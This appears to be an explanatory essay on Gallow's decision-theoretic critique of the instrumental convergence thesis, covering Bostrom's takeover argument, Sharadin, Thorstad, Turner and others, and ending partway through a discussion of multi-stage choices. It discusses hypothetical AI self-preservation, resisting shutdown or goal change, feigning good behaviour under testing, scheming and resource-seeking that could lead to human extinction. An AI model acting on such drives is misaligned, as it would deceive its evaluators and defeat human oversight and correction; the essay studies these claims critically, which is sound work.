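# Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence": Is the Instrumental Convergence Thesis Weaker Than Claimed?

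## What Bostrom claimed and how Gallow restates it

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel. Writers on artificial intelligence usually list five such means: survival, keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the list its best-known form and used it in an argument that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, might destroy humanity.

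In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to ask whether the thesis is true. He imagines an agent with randomly drawn desires and works out what it would choose. He finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resource acquisition. Gallow wrote the paper during a 2023 philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and posted a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* for comments. *Philosophical Studies* published the final version in April 2024.

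### The case for the five means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the early case at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. His example, in the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), is a chess robot whose utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) rewards only winning games. The robot should resist being unplugged, because it would then play no more chess. It should resist a change of goal for the same reason. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) adds that the robot would fight an attempt to make it play checkers in addition to chess, because it would then play less chess. Improving its search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game. More computing power would also help, as would money for chess books and tutors, and the utility function doesn't penalize robbing a bank to get that money.

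Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He also allows exceptions, such as a system in a conflict that might gain by rewriting its utility function to value retaliation even when retaliating harms it, provided its opponent can see the change and takes the threat seriously.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent can apply to any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. If this is true, we can't infer a machine's final goals from its intelligence alone, but convergent means still offer a way to predict some of its behaviour.

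Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal by surviving, and will do more if it still has the goal. He thinks keeping the goal is more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself or switch bodies. He also argues that better reasoning improves most kinds of decisions, and that better technology lets an agent produce more of whatever it values from the same inputs.

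Bostrom argues at more length that even a machine with no rivals would have reason to keep acquiring resources. With mature technology, he says, matter and energy could serve nearly any goal, and getting more would take less and less effort. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself, a single successful launch could begin the colonisation of much of the observable universe, so small gains would justify the effort. Even a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking its count, as long as checking had no relevant downside and no other act had higher expected utility.

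Bostrom hedges nearly all of this. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own (he mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on). An agent that can expand only by using a lot of resources may gain too little to justify it, and one that arrives late may find that competitors have taken everything within reach. Bostrom does discuss these drawbacks, but the one-sentence thesis that later writers quote leaves them out.

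### From convergent means to catastrophe

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined the two theses with a claim about first movers. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructs the argument. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage and with it the power to shape the future. Its final goals could easily be nothing like human ones. It would likely have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit, and humans are made of useful atoms and depend on many other nearby resources. It could therefore have the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

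The chapter is remembered for calling existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. Bostrom is more guarded in his own sentence, writing that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing" that outcome. Gallow notes that Bostrom never formulates the argument carefully and commits himself to less than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks building such a machine under present conditions would obviously kill everyone on Earth.

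Bostrom also uses convergence to answer people who expect safety tests to expose a dangerous machine. He argues that good behaviour under test is itself a convergent means, since friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to want to be released. The drawback, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, is that no record of good behaviour, however long, could then rule out the danger.

### Useful to have, rational to pursue

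Gallow first splits Bostrom's statement of the thesis in two. Bostrom wrote that attaining certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by a broad range of agents. Gallow calls the part before "implying" the convergent instrumental value thesis, which says that it would likely be useful for the agent to have power, technology, resources and so on. He reserves the name instrumental convergence thesis for the second part, which says that it will likely be rational for the agent to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad later made a three-part version of this division. Forecasts of doom depend on the claim about pursuit because they predict what a machine will do.

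Gallow objects to the word "implying". He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. His decision depends not only on how useful the money would be, but also on what the attempt would use up, its chance of success, the damage if it failed and what else he could do instead. He finds the same move from usefulness to behaviour in informal talk of what a machine "will be incentivised" to do. Speakers can defend the phrase as a remark about what would be useful and then draw conclusions about behaviour from it.

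Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence is different because resources and technology would cost it far less than they cost us. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should distrust armchair assumptions of that kind. This is a fair answer to the reply as he reports it, but a less complete answer to Bostrom. Bostrom's point about probes concerns how much matter and effort an expansion consumes, and technology can reduce that whatever the agent wants. Whether the agent minds the remaining delay or effort still depends on its desires. Gallow imagines a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any detour to gather resources would delay the milk.

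Gallow also objects to defining power in a way that guarantees its usefulness. Suppose "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. Then power is useful to every agent, but only in the sense that cost-free birthday candles are, and nobody predicts that robots will acquire birthday candles. Power in this sense also depends on the agent's ends, so there is no reason to think that humanity must lose power when a machine gains it. Other writers define power as having more options. The claim that power is useful to every agent is then substantive but doubtful, because more options take longer to consider, and having more than one's neighbours can cause resentment.

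### What it takes to promote a goal

In his claim about usefulness, Bostrom speaks of means that increase the chance of reaching a goal, but he doesn't say what the increase is measured against. Nathaniel Sharadin bases a separate challenge on this omission in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). Almost every philosopher agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom therefore needs to show that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal, and whether it does depends on what counts as promoting a goal.

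On probabilistic accounts, an act promotes a goal if it raises the goal's probability above some baseline, but it is hard to say what the baseline should be. Suppose it is the probability of success if the agent does nothing, and a job applicant will get the job only by leaving the committee alone. Doing nothing secures the job, but it cannot raise the probability above the baseline, so the account wrongly implies that doing nothing does not promote the applicant's goal.

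Measuring against the agent's chance of success just before acting fails for a different reason. Sharadin describes a scholar whose chance of tenure is 0.95 with regular publication, 0.75 with sporadic publication and 0.001 with none. The scholar will choose these courses with probabilities 0.88, 0.1 and 0.02, so the chance of tenure beforehand is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.91. Because 0.75 is below this baseline, publishing sporadically would count as working against tenure, which is absurd.

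Sharadin's remedy is to make promotion contrastive, so that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. This repairs the examples and weakens Bostrom's argument. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none does promote almost any goal, but that reason is dangerous only where a machine has just those two options, which should be rare. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be alarming in many more cases, but Sharadin thinks that for many goals the extra resources make no difference. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

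Accounts based on fit do not help Bostrom either. On these accounts, an act promotes a goal by making the world match the goal's content more closely. For an agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach, each additional grain counted does this. Owning vast resources does not make the world match that goal any more closely. A defender can say that the resources make a full count more probable, but that relies again on the probabilistic account and its problem with contrasts.

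The gum example is weaker than it looks. A shopper with money to spare could replace a lost dollar, so extra money might slightly raise the probability of getting the gum. Bostrom's 32-paperclip example is of the same type. Sharadin has a better argument about open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. He is willing to suppose that having more resources is always better for these goals, but he argues that pursuing extreme resources is typically harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so the attempt need not make success more likely. This is Gallow's distinction between having resources and pursuing them. Sharadin adds that Bostrom has given no argument that most possible goals are open-ended.

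### Worlds, desires and the 1/n test

Gallow does not rest his case on the faulty inference. The claim about pursuit might be true even if it does not follow from the claim about usefulness, so he tests it directly, and for that he needs a way to represent every desire an agent might have. He starts from worlds. A world is a complete way things might turn out, for all the agent knows. A desire function, D, assigns each world a number, which is higher the better the agent's desires are satisfied there. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each world is if the agent performs the act:

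EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability of world W supposing the agent does A, and the sum is over all worlds. Schools of decision theory interpret P_A differently, but they share the formula and the rule that a rational agent picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose an agent, which Gallow calls Sia, can either spend the day calculating digits of pi or try to obtain a second computer. Sia's desire function assigns 10 to calculating all day, 15 to trying and succeeding, and 4 to trying and failing. If the attempt has an even chance of success, its expected utility is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 4 = 9.5, so Sia should calculate, even though it would be better off with the second computer. If the chance of success rises to 0.6, the attempt's expected utility is 10.6, and Sia should try. A change in desires can have the same effect. If Sia assigns only 3 to a day of calculating, it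 should try when the odds are even, because 9.5 is greater than 3.

An observer who knows nothing of Sia's desires cannot do this calculation, but can ask how it would come out across all the desires Sia might have. For a given decision, Gallow puts a probability distribution over the possible desire functions and asks how likely each act is to come out best. With n acts available and no bias among them, each has a probability of 1/n. An act with a higher probability than that counts as a convergent means in his sense. This is a low threshold, since an act that Sia would choose from five with probability 0.25 meets it, even though the odds are three to one against Sia choosing it. (Gallow sometimes describes the test as "better than even odds", which is accurate only when there are two acts.) He knows of no natural way to put a probability distribution over decisions as well, so some of his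 results depend on which decision Sia faces.

Gallow grants Bostrom two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that a superintelligent machine would have desires, although plenty of existing technology performs tasks without wanting anything. The second is that, unless its makers plan carefully, those desires are effectively drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow considers doubts about both assumptions fair, and says that training a machine for a task might well make it more likely to want to do that task. The second assumption goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable each one is. Bostrom himself says that if designers are competent enough to build their aims into a machine, those aims are one basis for predicting what it will pursue.

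## Single choices by an agent with random desires

For each world, Gallow uses a probability distribution to represent our uncertainty about the number Sia's desire function assigns to it. Sia's desires count as randomly sampled if these distributions meet three conditions. They all have the same mean, μ, so we don't expect Sia to like any world better than any other. Each is symmetric around μ, so a value of μ + x or more is as likely as a value of μ − x or less. The values are also independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't change what we should expect about the rest. A further technical condition, continuity, rules out exact ties between acts with different consequences.

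Gallow assumes a finite number of worlds, so drawing each world's value independently from the same bell curve meets all these conditions. He calls these desires "normally sampled", and one of his five propositions needs them. A reader of his draft had suspected that no distribution could meet every condition. No distribution can be perfectly flat over all the real numbers, but Gallow doesn't require flatness.

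### Grand worlds and small worlds

How much the worlds include also matters. In a small-world decision, different acts can lead to the same world, but in a grand-world decision they can't, because a full description of each world includes what Sia did. Gallow borrows the terms loosely from the statistician Leonard Savage.

Suppose that in a small-world decision, Sia has, for each world, an act that is certain to bring that world about, and also one uncertain act that might bring about any of them. The expected utility of the uncertain act is an average of the values of the worlds, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So unless Sia likes all the worlds equally, some certain act is better. In a grand-world version, the uncertain act leads to worlds that none of the certain acts lead to, and Sia might prefer those worlds because it enjoys not knowing what the future holds.

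Gallow thinks grand worlds suit Bostrom's argument better, because a real agent may care about what it does on the way to a result. For example, Sia might most want to calculate digits of pi, and be able to take a break to put humanity's atoms to another use. A model that records only the end results leaves out the possibility that Sia would rather not interrupt its calculations. But many earlier formal studies of convergence start from small worlds.

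A drawback of using grand-world decisions with independent values is that knowing how much Sia would like owning a second computer it had bought doesn't help us predict how much it would like owning the same computer if it had stolen it. Some critics object that an agent would value such similar worlds alike.

Propositions 1 and 2 concern which desires are possible. Proposition 1 is that if two acts, A and B, have different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour A and infinitely many favour B. Some set of worlds is more probable under A than under B, say 0.6 against 0.5. A desire function that assigns 1 to every world in the set and 0 to every other world gives A an expected utility of 0.6 and B an expected utility of 0.5, so it favours A. Any other pair of numbers also favours A, as long as the worlds in the set get the higher one.

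According to Proposition 2, for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desire functions make that act better than every alternative. One such function assigns 1 to every world in which Sia performs the act and 0 to the rest, so Sia wants to perform the act for its own sake. Gallow treats both results as warm-up exercises, because the instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents are likely to do, and nobody denies that unusual desires are possible.

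### Even odds between any two acts

According to Proposition 3, if Sia's desires are randomly sampled, it is as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A. This holds for any two acts in any one-off decision, however complicated, with grand or small worlds.

To see why, measure every world's value from the mean, so that D(W) − μ is positive for worlds Sia likes more than expected and negative for the others. The difference between the two expected utilities is then

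EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × [D(W) − μ]

Each desire function has a mirror image, in which every world that was above the mean is the same distance below it, and vice versa. Symmetry and independence together make the two equally likely. Reversing all the values also reverses the sign of the difference, so whenever a desire function favours A, its mirror image favours B. The difference is therefore symmetric around zero, and each act is favoured half the time. Gallow reaches the same result with characteristic functions, a standard tool for adding independent quantities. The mirror argument does not require independence, so Proposition 3 also holds for dependent values as long as mirror images remain equally likely.

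To choose A from a longer list, Sia must prefer it to every other act on the list. The probability of that can't exceed the probability of preferring A to any particular one of them. So in a single choice, an act can pass the 1/n test but can't be more likely than not.

Proposition 5 states that in a grand-world decision with n available acts, the probability that Sia chooses any given act is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The act has a 50% chance of having higher expected utility than a first alternative. If it does, that is some evidence that its expected utility is high, so it has at least a 50% chance of exceeding the second alternative too, and the same reasoning applies to each further alternative. With three acts, each one's probability is therefore between 25% and 50%. The minimum is 12.5% with four acts and about 0.2% with ten.

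Neither limit should much reassure anyone worried about catastrophe. If one of Sia's three available acts would kill everyone, Sia would choose it with a probability of at least one quarter. Gallow asks whether rationality makes such an act more likely than the alternatives, and the risk could be serious even if it doesn't.

### Acts that leave less to chance

Even odds between every pair of acts don't imply equal odds among all of them. Suppose Sia has normally sampled desires and faces a grand-world decision. A bell curve centred on μ then describes our uncertainty about each act's expected utility, but some curves are wider than others. The expected utility of an act that might lead to many worlds is an average of many independent values, so the high ones tend to cancel the low ones. Similarly, a single roll of a die often gives a six, but the average of a hundred rolls is rarely far from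 3.5.

The width can be calculated exactly. When we add independent quantities, each multiplied by a weight, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances multiplied by the squared weights. The weights here are the probabilities of the worlds. If σ is the standard deviation of each world's value, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is σ × ‖P_A‖, where

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

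‖P_A‖ equals 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/√k for an act that leads to k equally likely worlds. Gallow says that an act with a higher ‖P_A‖ "leaves less up to chance". According to his Proposition 4, Sia becomes more likely to choose an act as its ‖P_A‖ rises, if the other acts stay the same.

Take three acts that lead to one, two and four worlds, with no world in common:

| Act | Possible results | ‖P‖ | Probability that Sia chooses it |
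|---|---|---|---|
| A | one certain world | 1 | 38% |
| B | two equally likely worlds | 0.71 | 33% |
| C | four equally likely worlds | 0.5 | 29% |

For three independent bell curves with the same centre, A has the highest value with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, where r is the correlation between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. The squared widths of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so r = 1/√(1.5 × 1.25), or about 0.73, and the probability is 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38. Gallow reports the same three percentages for a figure with three such curves. By symmetry, A is also the worst act 38% of the time. C comes second more often than either of the others, about 42% of the time.

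The effect can be larger than this, but it has a limit. If A's outcome remained certain while B and C each led to a million equally likely worlds, A's probability would be just under 50%, and B and C would have about 25% each.

Gallow's proof of Proposition 4 contains a slip, which the published version keeps. He writes the probability that the first act is best as

∫ φ(x) × Φ(x‖P₁‖/‖P₂‖) × Φ(x‖P₁‖/‖P₃‖) × … dx

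In this integral, x is the first act's expected utility, measured from the mean in units of its own standard deviation. φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(c) is the area under that curve to the left of c. Each Φ factor is the probability that one rival act has a lower expected utility than the first. Gallow says that every factor grows as ‖P₁‖ grows. That is true where x is positive, but where x is negative, a larger ‖P₁‖ makes the number inside the brackets more negative, so the factor shrinks.

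Pairing each positive x with −x repairs the proof. Suppose there are two rivals, and that at some positive x the first act beats them with probabilities p and q, both above one half. At −x it beats them with probabilities 1 − p and 1 − q, so the pair contributes in proportion to pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If an increase in ‖P₁‖ raises both p and q from 0.8 to 0.9, the first term rises from 0.64 to 0.81 and the second falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so the total rises from 0.68 to 0.82. The gain always outweighs the loss when there are at least two rivals. With only one rival, the total is p + (1 − p), which is always 1. The bias therefore needs at least three acts, as Proposition 3 implied.

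Gallow doesn't think this bias supports Bostrom's list. He sees no reason why acquiring resources or technology should generally leave less to chance. Cognitive enhancement seems to leave more, since Sia can't foresee what it will choose once its thinking has improved. And if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it. A defender of Bostrom could reply that resources give an agent control, which makes results more predictable. But ‖P_A‖ measures uncertainty about all of history, and an agent that controls its own project may still make the rest of the future harder to predict.

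It is harder to tell whether Sia would be biased towards eliminating humans. A reader of Gallow's draft suggested that Sia would be, because a world with fewer agents is more predictable. Gallow answers that even if the world would be more predictable afterwards, the attempt might not be. Its course would depend on how people responded at each stage, and people may be harder to predict when something is trying to kill them. He doesn't estimate ‖P_A‖ for such an act, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A bias also wouldn't make the act likely. Gallow compares this to asking people to pick a number up to a billion, where they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but not at all likely to say either.

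### Which desires count as random?

One critic of the draft Gallow posted in June 2023 agreed with his conclusion but rejected the idea of a randomly selected goal. The critic argued that every probability distribution over all possible goals is arbitrary except the one that actual AI training produces, and that it is far from obvious that this distribution is as dangerous as convergence arguments assume.

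Gallow's answer to another sceptical reader applies here too. He says he chose the most natural distribution he could think of, because he wanted to be charitable to the convergence thesis and to read it in light of the orthogonality thesis. He adds that anyone who thinks the distribution is wrong should say which one would make the convergence thesis true. This is a fair reply to Bostrom's defenders, because they claim to predict a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. But it doesn't show that Gallow's conditions describe any machine that someone might build.

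The symmetry condition matters more than its wording suggests. Suppose Sia cares only about a rare kind of success, so each world independently has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. Compare an act that leads to one certain world with an act that leads to either of two others with equal probability. The uncertain act has the higher expected utility if the certain world is worth 0 and at least one of the other two is worth 1, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.19, or about 17%. The certain act has the higher expected utility only about 10% of the time, and otherwise the acts tie. (Small random variations in value would satisfy the continuity condition and split the ties evenly.) The means are still equal and the values still independent, but Proposition 3 fails, and Sia is now more likely to prefer the act that leaves more to chance. If Sia instead disliked one world in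 ten and was indifferent to the rest, it would be more likely to prefer the certain act. An agent with a single goal that few worlds would satisfy has asymmetric desires like those in the first example.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, question a related way of reasoning from ignorance, the argument that AI systems will probably scheme (pretend to share our aims while working towards others) because so many goals could lead them to do so. They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when no evidence favours any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities, a problem known as Bertrand's paradox. *Against Self-Location* (2024) illustrates it with a needle that comes to rest at an unknown angle. The chance that the needle's vertical extent is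 less than half its length is one third if every angle is equally likely, but one half if every vertical extent is equally likely.

The bias towards leaving less to chance has a similar weakness, because it depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Suppose a closer look at act A in the table reveals four equally likely worlds instead of one, and Sia values each independently. A's ‖P‖ falls from 1 to 0.5, its probability falls from 38% to 32%, and B becomes the most likely choice at 37%. Gallow's worlds are complete, which settles in principle how finely to divide outcomes, but nobody can list the complete worlds that a real act might lead to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops independence and instead requires the distribution to treat all outcomes alike, rule out no desires in advance and give complete indifference a probability of zero. Treating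 outcomes alike still requires a list of them.

A finer list would not answer the objection about training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops that objection against theorems that count how many ways of reassigning an agent's values among outcomes would favour a given act. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour a crime, but barely changes the chance that the person commits one. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of a machine with imperfect training and a reasonable capacity to learn values. His point also limits what we can infer from Proposition 3 about trained machines, because its proof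 gives each desire function the same weight as its mirror image. Thorstad reads Gallow as showing that establishing a dangerous tendency to seek power requires more substantive assumptions about the agents.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar view in a 2026 essay. He rejects the claim that convergence is a fact about the set of possible plans and has nothing to do with "AI psychology", by which he means anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. Rob Bensinger defended a version of this claim in 2023. He argued that carrying out a random plan from all those that would achieve something as hard as emulating a brain on a computer would very probably kill everyone, so the danger lies in the task itself.

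Turner replies that Bensinger counts plans, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about goals, and that counting either requires a probability distribution. Bensinger's random draw weights plans by their length, which is already an assumption about how an AI selects them. Turner accepts that the world limits what any plan can achieve. If a hallway has a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other, a person in it can't have both, but the hallway doesn't determine which door they take. Likewise, the world determines how much less likely an AI is to succeed if it considers only safe plans, but whether the AI accepts that loss depends on how it chooses. By this standard, the agent in Gallow's model has a psychology too, since it has random desires and maximises expected utility.

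One reader objected that counting can still be a good first explanation. When someone slides shut a door between two equal containers of gas, there is almost no chance of trapping more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door fast enough could in principle do it, but that gives us no reason to doubt the prediction for an ordinary door. The reader left open whether AI systems are like the gas.

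Turner allows for a weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success produces systems which select dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so common. This conjecture is about the effects of training, so some of the evidence for it would have to come from trained systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines one language model at several stages of training, similarly treats Gallow's argument as changing what the evidence has to show.

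## Choices made in sequence: options, desires and survival

Resources and better technology usually help an agent through its later choices, so a single choice is a poor test of Bostrom's list. Gallow therefore turns to decisions with several stages, where philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should choose. A contingency plan specifies what to do at every point of choice the agent might reach. A resolute chooser picks the best such plan at the start and keeps to it, even if it reaches a point where breaking the plan would have higher expected utility. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will choose later and picks its present act based on that prediction. Sophisticated choice is the more orthodox view.

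Sophisticated and resolute agents can act differently when they can't trust their later selves. In one of Gallow's examples, a sophisticated agent that wants only paperclips gives up 90 of them to avoid learning a fact, because it foresees that knowing the fact would lead it to a choice that leaves it with even fewer. A resolute agent keeps the 90 and relies on its plan. An agent that can bind its later self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, behaves like a resolute agent whichever theory it accepts.

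For a resolute chooser, a whole plan works like a single act, so the earlier results carry over. Sia is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse (Proposition 3), and if its desires are normally sampled, it is biased towards plans that leave less to chance (Proposition 4). The bias towards more choices arises because many different plans can begin with the same first step.

### Take or Wait?

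In Gallow's game "Take or Wait?", Sia can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Suppose there are ten prizes, and waiting on the ninth day brings the tenth. Worlds differ only in what Sia chose and which prize it got, so there are ten worlds. Suppose also that Sia's values for these worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution.

A resolute Sia has ten plans: take the first prize, wait once and take the second, and so on. The first plan needs no instructions for later days, because Sia won't reach them. Every plan has a certain result, so none leaves more to chance than another, and each is the best with probability 1/10. Only one plan is to take the first prize, so Sia takes it with probability 1/10 and waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

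A sophisticated Sia reasons backwards. On the ninth day it would take the better of the last two prizes. On the eighth it would compare the eighth prize with the better of those two, and so on back to the first day, when it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. The first prize is better than all nine others with probability 1/10, so the answer is the same. The two kinds of chooser agree here because Sia's desires don't change and it learns nothing on the way that would alter its ranking.

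The exact figure depends on the assumption that the values are identically distributed. Gallow's looser conditions for randomly sampled desires let the values of some worlds vary far more than others. If the value of the first prize varied a great deal and the rest hardly varied, Sia would either love the first prize or hate it, and would take it almost half the time. As with any act in a single choice, the probability can't exceed one half, so Sia is always more likely to wait, but sometimes only slightly.

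### Keeping one's desires

The usual argument for goal preservation, set out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, is that an agent fixated on its utility function will never choose to alter it. Gallow's result is weaker because Sia may care about the change itself.

In Gallow's example, Sia will end up with either *a* or *b*. It can keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b* later, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. In the small-world version, Sia cares only about which of the two it gets. Half the time it prefers *a*, so it is indifferent between keeping and changing its desires. The other half it prefers *b*, so it should keep them. If Sia tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it keeps its desires 3/4 of the time.

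In the grand-world version, getting *a* with the old desires and getting *a* with the new ones are different worlds, and Sia may like either better. Sia gets the better of two worlds if it keeps its desires, and one particular world if it changes them. If the values of these three worlds are independent and identically distributed, the highest is in the first pair with probability 2/3, so Sia keeps its desires that often. Gallow says only that the probability is more than 50%. The mechanism is the same as in "Take or Wait?". If Sia could choose among nine outcomes after keeping its desires, it would keep them 9/10 of the time.

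This calculation assumes that Sia will act on its new desires. If it could commit in advance to choosing *b* whatever it came to want, changing its desires would also give it a choice of two worlds, and the odds would be even.

Gallow expects the bias to appear in many other decisions, but not all. He describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one reverses the change. The agent can't press the left button even once without changing its desires, so its desires give it no reason to preserve them.

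### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for goal preservation altogether. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without failing to take a required means to any goal it has. Until it drops the goal, it hasn't failed at anything, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own. Ronya, for example, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday, and on their account she is never instrumentally irrational.

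A critic adapted another example from Southan and colleagues to argue that the irrationality comes earlier. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose the goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall blue and knows that her decision will leave it unfinished. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this type of objection, and they answer that means-rationality lets an agent set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic replies that an agent is means-irrational when it doesn't take the necessary means to a goal it has, even if it no longer has the goal when the failure comes. Keeping the goal is one of those means, and Marian neglects it while she still wants the wall blue.

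Gallow and Southan and colleagues mean different things by preserving a goal. In Gallow's sense, Sia preserves its desires as long as it doesn't change them, so an agent that dies has not failed to preserve them. He asks how often Sia's present desires would favour keeping them unchanged. Those desires assign a value to every world, including worlds in which Sia later wants something else. If changing its desires would lead to a world that it now likes less, changing them is irrational. Southan and colleagues ask whether rationality requires an agent to keep a goal, and they judge a later failure by the goals the agent has at that later time. In a discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational, and denies only that dropping it is irrational. Southan also says that the argument is not a prediction of what any agent will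 do.

The objection therefore does not undermine the 2/3 figure for agents that rank whole futures by their present desires, as every agent in Gallow's model does. It is stronger against the claim that any rational agent will protect its goals, because a machine's goals might work differently. One reader compared an agent that scores each future moment by the standards it has now with one that uses whatever standards it will have then. The second agent has no reason to protect its present standards and would be willing to adopt ones that are easy to satisfy. The reader thought we are likely to build the first kind, partly because people are roughly like that and current AI systems seem to be too. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it relies on assumptions about the machine that go beyond instrumental rationality.

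### Russian roulette and human extinction

A dead agent makes no choices, so the bias towards more choices favours survival in some decisions, though not all. If switching off led to one world and staying on let Sia choose among nine others, the numbers would be the same as in "Take or Wait?", and Sia would stay on 9/10 of the time.

Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. The bias is towards acts that can lead to more choices, even if they don't guarantee them. Only playing can lead to more choices here, so the bias favours playing despite the risk of death.

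Suppose Sia has normally sampled desires, each world records only what happens, and the game stops after two rounds. Sia has three plans: stay safe, play once and then stop, or play twice. If all three were equally likely, as Gallow supposes for simplicity, Sia would play 2/3 of the time. But the two plans that involve playing leave more to chance, with ‖P‖ values of about 0.85 and 0.73 respectively, compared with 1 for the safe plan. With this adjustment, Sia plays about 64% of the time and dies about 15% of the time. If there were only one round, Sia would have two plans and be equally likely to choose either, and each extra round makes playing more likely.

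The result looks strange because most of us assume that an agent would rather live, which Gallow's model does not assume. Sia's desire function also gives a value to worlds in which it dies early or never exists, just as people can want to die or to have never been born. On average, Sia values worlds in which it dies as highly as any others. A critic can fairly reply that most goals anyone would give a machine require the machine to keep working, but that is a claim about which goals machines will have.

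Gallow also doubts that these two biases make human extinction more likely. People might threaten Sia's existence, so a future without them could leave it with more choices. But he notes that other agents tend to force decisions on us, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. He offers this as a possibility and doesn't try to count the choices on either side.

The bias towards keeping desires is more worrying, because people might want to shut Sia down to change what it wants. Gallow accepts that Sia may be unlikely to allow this, and that people would remain a threat to its desires as long as they were around. He answers that people might also help satisfy those desires, depending on what they are, and that other biases could outweigh this one in a real decision. These replies give reasons for uncertainty but don't show that the risk is low.

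### Best plans and first steps

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of his examples contained anything like the means on Bostrom's list, such as gaining technology now to use later. The reader proposed a model with a million time steps, in which a list of 1,000 numbers describes the state of the world and Sia's desires over whole histories are drawn at random. Sia can make small edits to the numbers, or it can first take actions that correspond to gaining resources, technology or intelligence, which give it more control later. The reader expected nearly all random desires to favour taking those actions early.

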